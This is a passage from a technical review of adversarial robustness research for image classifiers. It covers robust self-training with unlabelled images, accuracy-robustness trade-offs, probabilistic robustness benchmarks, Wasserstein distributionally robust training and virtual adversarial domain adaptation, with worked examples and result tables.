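Carmon and colleagues tested the idea with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled subset of it. Carmon's team trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else, then kept the 50,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class that it classified most confidently. They excluded near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images.

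Robust self-training trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to assign a fixed pseudo-label to each extra image. A new network then learns from all the images with the TRADES loss. At a radius of 8/255, this network kept 62.5% accuracy under a tuned PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starts, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Training with the same extra images but without the robust loss gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero accuracy under attack.

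The SVHN house-number dataset includes 531,000 extra labelled images, so pseudo-labels could be compared directly with true labels. At a radius of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

Stronger augmentation was not a substitute for the extra photographs. Carmon and colleagues added two augmentation methods to robust training on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, raised accuracy under attack from 47.5% to 51.2%. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image operations, left accuracy under attack at 47.4%. Both methods had clearly improved ordinary training. In semi-supervised classification, by contrast, varied alterations of each image did better than VAT's perturbations.

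Uesato and colleagues obtained similar results with few labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under an attack of 20 sign steps was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images also had labels.

Their gains from Tiny Images depended more on the attack and the network. With 200,000 extra images and a network as deep as the TRADES one, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.2% under a 20-step attack, but only from 52.6% to 53.4% under the MultiTargeted attack. A network three times as deep reached 56.3%, but they had no equally deep network trained without the extra images for comparison. With 500,000 images, the shallower network's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attributed to a larger share of irrelevant pictures. Carmon and colleagues selected their images differently and did not see such a drop, but they did not report a MultiTargeted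 result for their 62.5% network.

### Fixed labels or moving targets

Uesato and colleagues tried two training targets for unlabelled images: a fixed pseudo-label, and the network's own current output, as in VAT. Using the current output with PGD raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 12.9 points over training on the 4,000 labels alone. VAT, adapted to the L-infinity limit, raised it by about half as much. The difference suggests that repeated steps matter considerably more for robustness than for clean accuracy, where extra power iterations made no difference. Fixed pseudo-labels did better still on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and combining the two targets worked best.

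Carmon and colleagues found a larger difference with all the CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 extra images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Extra images, moving targets | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Extra images, fixed pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |

They suggest that the quality of the targets is responsible. An ordinary network labels about 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but a network in robust training never becomes that accurate, so it has poorer predictions to learn from. The entropy term had improved VAT in 2017 but was harmful here. On a smaller network, even a weight of 0.6 lowered accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 43.4%, and a weight of 3 lowered clean accuracy to 19.1%.

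It is less clear how accurate the pseudo-labels need to be. Uesato and colleagues made nearly half of them wrong and still did 6 to 8 points better than with no unlabelled images. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argue that label quality is the bottleneck. Using 4,000 labels and a much smaller network, they found that better pseudo-labels raised both clean and robust accuracy, especially with many unlabelled images. They proposed training two networks that correct each other's labels. The two findings are compatible, since poor labels can be better than none and still leave room for improvement.

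Two other teams worked on the problem in the same year. According to Carmon and colleagues, Najafi and colleagues replaced each pseudo-label with a mixture of labels whose weights depend on the adversarial loss. Zhai and colleagues treated the network's current predictions as true labels at every step. Neither team added new images to CIFAR-10.

### Robust overfitting

Extra images also help with robust overfitting, the late decline in accuracy under attack on test images. Carmon and colleagues saw it when they tried to reproduce TRADES without extra data. Towards the end of training, clean accuracy kept improving while accuracy under attack fell. With their own settings, the final network had 50.8% accuracy under attack. With the original TRADES settings, they reached 54.1%, but only by using validation images to select an earlier version of the network. They saw no such decline with the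 500,000 extra images.

The choice of loss also affects the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. In *PRBench*, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.0 points higher on training images than on test images after PGD training, but 16.1 points higher after TRADES. Adversarial logit pairing had the smallest gap of the adversarial methods, 8.4 points, perhaps partly because it fitted the data less well.

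*PRBench* offers a theoretical explanation by bounding the gap. One term in the bound is proportional to the number of weight updates and grows with the radius. A penalty that keeps clean and perturbed outputs close can reduce this term. But the term does not shrink as the number of training images grows, and it does not disappear at a radius of zero, where there is no attack. The bound is therefore too loose to explain why extra images helped so much.

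### Generated images and larger networks

Later work replaced web photographs with generated images. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, can produce millions of training examples after learning only from CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reported 66.1% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 with this approach, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 70.7%.

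*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robust accuracy depends on network size and the number and quality of images. Its best network reached about 74% under AutoAttack. Extrapolating the trends gave a ceiling near 90%. A small test suggested that people have a similar limit, because some perturbations within the radius changed what the image showed.

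RobustBench, a public ranking based mainly on AutoAttack, tracks such results. In 2024 *MeanSparse* reported robust accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255, both records at the time. Its method takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Thresholding features this way can hide gradients that an attack could use, as in Mądry and colleagues' digit network, so this gain needs more scrutiny than one from training alone.

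### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In TRADES, $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

In some constructed problems, no classifier can minimize both natural and robust error. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\epsilon$ and alternate the two classes from strip to strip. The best ordinary classifier labels every strip correctly and has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

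Tsipras and colleagues gave an earlier example with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. The weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues replied that real images are not arranged like this. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in some pixel, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. A perturbed image within that radius is still much closer to its original than to any image of another class. An accurate and robust classifier for these images must therefore exist, and Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training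 methods. Their argument does not show that a network trained on 50,000 examples can be both accurate and robust on new images.

The experiments with extra data support part of the reply. Carmon and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by adding photographs, so at least some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from having too few images. But their robust network was still 6.7 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* also combines TRADES with unlabelled inputs. For these inputs, an ordinarily trained network supplies the target for both the clean and the perturbed outputs, so the robust network is trained to match the predictions of a more accurate one.

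Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, examined which training images cause the loss of accuracy. They selected CIFAR-10 images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing it on the remaining images seriously harmed robustness. One possible reason is that the network would misclassify most images so close to the decision boundary under a full attack anyway, so training gains little by defending them.

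Wang and colleagues use smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary and add a consistency penalty. To compute the penalty, their method makes two augmented copies of an image, perturbs both and blends them. The penalty encourages the network's output for this blend to match its outputs for the unperturbed copies, blended in the same proportion. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change steadily along the path to a perturbed image, as long as the predicted class stays the same. The penalty resembles the earlier ones on departures from linearity, but applies to the network's layers instead of its loss. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 newer ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

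### Robustness to most perturbations

Some applications only need a network to withstand nearly all random perturbations, not the worst one. *PRBench* calls this probabilistic robustness and measures it as the probability that a correct prediction stays correct when noise is added to the image. The benchmark covers 229 networks, seven datasets and 13 training methods, some of which directly train for robustness to random noise.

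Its main finding is that adversarial training usually gives more probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it, while those methods do not match adversarial training against worst-case perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. A method that draws many random perturbations and trains on the most damaging ones kept 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but had zero under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

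However, the benchmark's measure counts only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, so it does not reflect the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows this estimate for uniform noise of up to 0.03 and up to 0.12 per pixel.

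| Training | Clean accuracy | Stay correct, 0.03 | Stay correct, 0.12 | Share of all images, 0.03 | Share of all images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 83.0% | 78.8% |

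By this estimate, training on random noise is about ten points better than adversarial training at the smaller noise level. At the larger level, training on Gaussian noise does as well as PGD. Adversarial training does better when the test noise is Gaussian and large, with about 77% of all images compared with 66% at the 0.12 level. Noise training is also much faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data for uniform noise, compared with 30 for PGD.

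A hybrid method in the benchmark runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the result surrounded by the largest region of misclassified inputs. Its clean accuracy was 86.4%, and it kept 95.5% of its correct answers under uniform noise at the 0.12 level, both slightly better than PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.0%, about two points lower than PGD's, and each pass took 160 seconds.

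## From perturbed points to shifted distributions, 2017 to 2026

Most of the methods so far give every input its own radius, so an adversary who leaves one image unchanged cannot perturb another any further. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the adversary choose a new distribution of inputs, with a single limit or penalty on its overall distance from the training data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, showed that when the penalty is large enough, ordinary gradient steps solve the adversary's problem. They also derived an upper bound on the loss that such shifts can cause.

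### A budget for the whole dataset

A transport plan turns one distribution into another by specifying how much probability to move from each point to each other point. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance moved among all such plans. Here the distance between two inputs is their squared L2 distance, and changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so the adversary can alter only the inputs.

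An adversary limited to an average squared distance of 0.01 over 100 training images can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. A fixed radius of 0.1 for each image rules out the second option. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that the fixed radius is the extreme case in which the Wasserstein distance measures the largest move instead of an average.

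Suppose the loss gradients at two training points have lengths 1 and 3. An adversary that moves each point by a fixed radius of 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.2. An adversary that can divide the same average squared distance between the points moves them 0.045 and 0.134, in proportion to their gradient lengths, and raises the average loss by about 0.224. In general, for small budgets, the fixed radius penalises the average gradient length, while the shared budget penalises the root mean square, which gives more weight to the few inputs where the loss is steepest.

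### One search per training point

Let $L(z)$ be the loss at input $z$, with the weights and label held fixed, and let $\hat P$ be the distribution of the $n$ training examples. The adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of Wasserstein distance $W$ and solves

$$\max_P\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L] - \lambda\, W(P,\hat P)\big\}.$$

A search over all distributions looks hopeless, but it breaks up into small pieces. Any plan for moving the data has an average value of $L(z) - \lambda\|z-x\|_2^2$, where $x$ is the starting point and $z$ the destination. The destination of one training point places no restriction on the others, so the adversary does best by sending each point to wherever this difference is largest. The maximum is therefore

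$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\lambda(x_i), \qquad \phi_\lambda(x) = \max_z\big\{L(z)-\lambda\|z-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

A similar duality result covers a hard budget $\rho$ on the distance:

$$\max_{W(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L] = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_i\phi_\lambda(x_i)\Big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues fix $\lambda$ instead of the budget $\rho$, which they compute afterwards as the average squared distance that the points moved.

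The penalty also makes the search easier. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance the input moves. The loss then curves upwards by at most $s$ in any direction, and subtracting the penalty reduces that curvature by $2\lambda$. If $\lambda > s/2$, the penalized loss is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it at a steady rate.

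For the loss $z^2/2$ and a single data point at 1, the clean loss is 0.5. Since $s = 1$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives a worst point of $2\lambda/(2\lambda-1)$ and a penalised loss of $\lambda/(2\lambda-1)$.

| $\lambda$ | Worst point | Loss there | Price paid | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.617 | 0.062 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
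| 0.6 | 6 | 18 | 15 | 3 |

With $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.5, gradient ascent goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the distance to the maximum each time. At $\lambda = 0.5$ or below there is no maximum, because the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty and the adversary can push the point away without limit. At $\lambda = 5$ the search is very easy, but the penalised loss is barely above the clean loss. A penalty large enough to make the problem tractable can also leave the adversary with little power.

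The training loop repeats two steps:

1. For each example in the batch, start at the original input and take gradient steps uphill on $L(z)-\lambda\|z-x\|_2^2$. Sinha and colleagues took 15.
2. Hold the resulting points fixed and update the weights to lower the loss there.

This is close to PGD training, but with a penalty in place of the projection. When $\lambda$ is above the threshold, the worst point is unique, which rules out the ties that can make a PGD update raise the worst loss. Sinha and colleagues proved that the weights converge to a stationary point at the same rate as in ordinary training, apart from a fixed error from stopping the inner search early. The method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

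The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes rectified linear units because they have a kink at zero. For networks with these units, finding the exact worst point is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units, which are smooth, in their image experiments.

### The certificate and its limits

The certificate extends the bound from the training examples to the true distribution $P_0$ from which they came. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

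$$\max_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_i\phi_\lambda(x_i) + e_n(t)$$

for all weights, budgets and prices at once. The last term allows for the training examples being only a sample. Without that term, the bound is exact for the training data when $\rho$ equals the distance the points moved during the search. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the point moved a squared distance of 1, and the bound is $1 + 1 = 2$, the loss at the worst point. For a budget of 0.25, the same $\lambda$ gives a looser bound of 1.25, while the true worst loss is 1.125.

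The sampling term is the weak part because, in one version of the theorem, it grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of weights, and modern networks often have more weights than training examples. Sinha and colleagues conceded that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. They also gave a version without a sampling term, which replaces the training data with a fixed set of test examples. That version covers only shifts of those examples with their assigned labels.

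Both versions limit the average loss, which limits the error rate only indirectly. If a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that input is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.1 therefore still allows an error rate of up to 14%.

The certificate also requires the true maximum of the penalised loss for each example. For the main network trained on MNIST digits, this loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. If the search missed the maximum for some of the other images, the computed bound would be too low.

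Many real shifts fall outside any budget of this kind. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 brightens it only slightly but moves it a squared distance of 30.7. An average budget of 0.25, equivalent to moving every image by 0.5, would allow this change in fewer than one image in a hundred, while a camera with a brighter sensor would change them all. The budget also excludes any change in the mix of classes, however small. If cats make up 50% of the training images and 51% of the test images, any plan that turns one distribution into the other must change some labels, and changing a label has infinite cost.

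### Digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues compared their method on MNIST with one-step and multi-step adversarial training. They set the other methods' L2 radius to the root-mean-square distance that their own training moved the images. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean digits correctly, and the network trained with their method withstood small PGD attacks best, under both L2 and L-infinity limits. When they halved $\lambda$, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between methods became less clear. Methods trained with L-infinity limits did better against large perturbations.

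The attacks took only 15 steps, and the new method made the gradients near the test images much smaller, which can hinder such attacks. These results are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a test with AutoAttack would be.

The method also applies to control. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for at most 400 steps. During training, the adversary shifted the state that followed each action towards lower reward, subject to a penalty. Sinha and colleagues then tested the agent under changed physics and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

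| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, and they appeared under physical changes that the adversary never made directly. But the only comparison was with an agent trained on unaltered physics, and random changes to the state might have helped as much.

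### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

Mehrabi and colleagues asked whether robustness to shifted distributions must cost accuracy even with unlimited data and computation. For linear regression with squared error, the answer follows from an exact formula. If the clean error of a model with weights $\theta$ is $\mathrm{SR}(\theta)$ and the adversary can move the inputs by a root-mean-square distance $\epsilon$, the worst error is

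$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta) = \Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)} + \epsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

Moving an input by a distance $a$ along $\theta$ changes the prediction by $a\|\theta\|_2$. The adversary's best strategy is to move each input in proportion to its existing prediction error, which raises the root-mean-square error by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

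| Weights | Clean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| True weights shrunk to 42% | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| Zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights give the lowest clean error, but shrinking them gives the lowest worst-case error. More data helped in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, but it would not help here because the formula already uses the true distribution.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness does not always occur. Mehrabi and colleagues proved that for two round Gaussian clusters and L2 perturbations, the linear classifier with the lowest clean error is also the most robust. The trade-off generally reappears when perturbations are measured in another norm.

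They also computed the trade-off for networks with a fixed random first layer, using an approximation valid for small budgets. Increasing the width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both errors, but the trade-off remained. All these results concern restricted families of models, and a more flexible model might avoid the trade-off.

### Moving the data, then reweighting it

Training with a Wasserstein budget accounts for an adversary but not for sampling error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that such training still suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines late in training. In their method, the adversary first moves the data within a Wasserstein budget, then changes how often each example occurs, within a limit $\gamma$ on the KL divergence.

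In practice, their method searches for perturbed images and then gives more weight to those with high loss. With losses $L_i$ on $n$ perturbed examples, it chooses weights $p_i$ that sum to 1 and solve

$$\max_p \sum_i p_iL_i \quad\text{with}\quad \frac1n\sum_i \log\frac{1}{np_i}\le\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the weights become about 0.29 and 0.71, and the training loss rises from 2 to 2.43.

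Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The table gives the final and highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | Attack, final | Attack, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| Wasserstein budget | 83.9% | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| Wasserstein and KL budgets | 83.3% | 48.6% | 52.0% |

The combined method more than halved the decline seen with PGD training, from 7.8 points to 3.4. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was also higher, at 44.1% compared with 41.6%. On CIFAR-100, the decline shrank only from 7.5 points to 5.9. Its highest accuracy during training was slightly lower than PGD's on both datasets, so someone who can use validation images to stop training early has little reason to prefer it.

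Liu and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the robust training loss bounds the loss under attack on new data if training uses a slightly larger budget than the attack. The theorem gives no guarantee for the networks in their experiments, because it is informative only if $n\gamma$ exceeds the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. They argue that this number is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways, but even two balls per direction would make $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, while 50,000 training images and $\gamma = 0.1$ give $n\gamma = 5{,}000$.

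### Wasted distance

Sinha and colleagues' guarantees require $\lambda$ to exceed half the smoothness constant, which is hard to bound for deep networks. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out that even for the simpler question of how fast a network's output can change, known upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet. A $\lambda$ large enough to ensure the guarantees hold would leave the perturbed images almost unchanged. At useful values of $\lambda$, the penalised loss has many peaks, and gradient ascent from each training point may stop at a poor one.

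These separate searches can also waste distance. Suppose the search sends points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ to destinations $T(x_1),\dots,T(x_k)$. The map $T$ is cyclically monotone if no exchange of destinations lowers the total squared distance:

$$\sum_i\|x_i-T(x_i)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sum_i\|x_i-T(x_{\sigma(i)})\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every reordering } \sigma.$$

The best adversary must satisfy this condition. If examples with the same label exchange destinations, the total loss stays the same, so any saving in distance raises the penalised loss. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that a map falls short of the best penalised loss by at least $\lambda$ times the average squared distance that such exchanges could save.

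Their example has a loss with two hills of heights 200 and 500, and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 3$ on squared distance. Gradient ascent takes the point $(-1, 1)$ to $(2.17, 1.98)$ on the lower hill and $(1, -1)$ to $(-3.96, -2.00)$ on the higher one, so the points switch sides. Exchanging their destinations reduces the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0 and raises the average penalised loss from 259 to 272. Sending both points to the higher hill raises that average to 403, so most of the gain comes from reaching the higher hill rather than from reducing the distance.

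One of their two remedies, multi-start particle ascent, exploits this by sharing destinations within a batch. For each example, the method evaluates the points found from all the others, moves to the one with the highest penalised loss for that example, and continues uphill from there. After several rounds and a final reassignment, switching to another example's destination would not raise any example's penalised loss, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity within the batch. The search also approaches the global maximum as the batch grows, for any positive $\lambda$, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

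The other remedy trains a second network to produce the perturbed inputs. This network computes a convex function of the original input, and the gradient of that function is the perturbed input. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so two points can never swap order. In higher dimensions, the corresponding property is that the gradient is cyclically monotone.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, $\lambda = 30$ and attacks of L2 radius 0.5. They also tested WFR, which represents the adversary by a set of sampled points around each image.

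| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Wasted squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% | – |
| Fixed radius | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 0.00081 |
| Point-by-point search with a price | 90.1% | 52.4% | 48.9% | 0.00080 |
| WFR | 91.0% | 53.3% | 50.4% | 0.00563 |
| Unconstrained network as adversary | 89.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 0.00325 |
| Multi-start search | 91.4% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 0.00047 |
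| Convex-network adversary | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 0.0000001 |

Both remedies improved robustness, and their clean accuracy was no lower than that of the other robust methods. The point-by-point search, which follows Sinha and colleagues' method but with a penalty on perturbations too small for their guarantees to hold, did slightly worse than a fixed radius. The convex-network adversary took about six times as long to train as the fixed radius and three times as long as the point-by-point search.

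Wasted distance probably does not explain the gains. At $\lambda = 30$, the waste measured for the point-by-point search accounts for a shortfall of only 0.024 in the loss. WFR wasted seven times as much and was still more robust. There is also little distance to save here. If every image moves by at most 0.5 and any two images are at least 1 apart, exchanging destinations cannot save distance. Two CIFAR-10 images less than 1 apart would be near-duplicates, differing by less than 5 of the 255 brightness levels (root mean square).

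The better evidence for the convex design is its 13-point lead under AutoAttack over an unconstrained network of the same depth and width. But the convex network also started close to leaving every image unchanged, which makes training more stable, so convexity may not explain the whole lead. The table gives one figure for each method and doesn't report variation between runs. The gains over other robust methods also don't amount to general robustness, since on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the convex-network method scored 82.6% and ordinary training scored 87.1%.

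The control experiment used a cart-pole task with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The adversary shifted the pole's mass and length, and the harder test conditions lay outside the training range. The table shows the average number of steps at $\lambda = 1$.

| Training | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Point-by-point search | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
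| Multi-start search | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Convex-network adversary | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The convex-network adversary produced the best policy in every condition, and also at two lower values of $\lambda$. But the ordinarily trained policy lasted only 186 steps even in the original environment, so it had hardly learned the task. It kept 85% of its original score under strong gravity, while the convex-network policy kept 57%. Much of the convex-network policy's advantage therefore comes from balancing the pole better in the original environment. Sinha and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that their robust agent learned faster than the ordinary one on unaltered physics. They suggested that the perturbations make an agent explore more.

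## Whether worst-case training helps with shifts nobody chose, 2018 to 2026

Unlike an attacker's perturbation, the change that comes with a new camera, writer or room isn't chosen to do the most harm, but it is often far larger than the radii used in robust training. How much worst-case training helps depends partly on what the developer knows about the new source. If the developer has unlabelled examples from it, the problem resembles semi-supervised learning, where the virtual adversarial loss first proved useful.

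### Labels from one source, inputs from another

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples from one domain, such as handwritten digits, but only unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the classifier will be used, such as photographs of house numbers.

Domain adversarial training, a common approach, trains two networks against each other without perturbing the inputs. The first network turns each input into a list of features, and the second, the discriminator, predicts from those features which source the input came from. The first network learns to classify the labelled examples while making the two sources indistinguishable to the discriminator.

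Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, showed that matching the features is not enough, because a flexible network can match the two collections in many ways, including one that gives photographed 7s the features of handwritten 1s. When they matched the features one layer before the output, a simple classifier could hardly tell the sources apart, with an estimated divergence of 0.002 out of a possible 0.69. Accuracy was 98.6% on the handwritten digits but only 35.0% on the house numbers. When they matched the features six layers before the output, the estimated divergence was 0.486, but accuracy on the house numbers was higher, at 60.3%. The estimates are lower bounds, so the features one layer before the output may differ in ways that the simple classifier missed.

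A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues points to the same weakness:

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \tfrac12 d + e^*.$$

Here $e^*$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can reach on the two sources. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one source than on the other, and the distance $d$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in the family. If the sources do not overlap and the family is unrestricted, some pair agrees everywhere on one source and nowhere on the other. Then $d = 2$, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

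Shu and colleagues restricted the family using the cluster assumption. Their first method, virtual adversarial domain adaptation (VADA), minimises

$$\ell(\text{source labels}) + \lambda_d\,M + \lambda_s V_s + \lambda_t\,(V_t + H_t),$$

where $M$ measures how well the discriminator can separate the sources, $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the virtual adversarial losses on the source and target inputs, and $H_t$ is the average entropy of the outputs on the target. The last two terms work together as they did in semi-supervised learning.

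Their second method, DIRT-T, starts from the VADA network and discards the labelled source, because the best classifier for both sources together may not be the best for the target. It minimises

$$\lambda_t\,(V_t + H_t) + \beta \operatorname*{average}_{\text{target } x} D\big(p_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y|x)\big),$$

with an earlier version of the network as the "old" one, which training replaces at regular intervals. The last term limits how far the outputs can move in each round. Limiting the change in the weights would not do the same, since a small change in the weights can produce a very different classifier. When Shu and colleagues removed this term while adapting between two sets of small photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, target accuracy began to fall immediately.

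### What the penalty added

They then removed only the virtual adversarial loss and repeated the experiments. The table gives accuracy on the target. MNIST-M consists of handwritten digits blended with patches of colour photographs.

| Source → target | Source labels only | VADA without the loss | VADA | DIRT-T without the loss | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
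| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 68.6% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 86.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 78.3% | – | – |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 69.2% | 73.3% |

The loss raised VADA's accuracy on six of the seven tasks, by 0.8 to 11.4 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.8 points on the other. The largest gain, on the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, shrank to 3.1 points after the second phase, because refinement with the entropy term alone reached 96.3%.

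The timing of the loss mattered. Shu and colleagues also trained VADA without it and added it only in the second phase. Accuracy still reached 99.4% on handwritten digits, but on house numbers it was 69.8%, compared with 76.5% when both phases used the loss. A poor start was probably hard to repair because refinement begins from the network's own predictions, and a smoothness penalty can preserve mistakes as well as correct answers.

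These figures measure the value of the penalty as a whole. Measuring how much of that value comes from searching for the worst direction would require a control with random directions, like the one Miyato and colleagues ran in 2017.

On the hardest task, adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, instance normalisation raised VADA's accuracy from 47.5% to 73.3%, while the virtual adversarial loss added 6.5 points. Instance normalisation is a simple change to the images that removes each one's overall brightness and contrast in every colour channel. On four other tasks it lowered VADA's accuracy by about two to three points. Where the developer can guess how two sources differ, removing that difference directly can improve accuracy more than smoothing the network in every direction.

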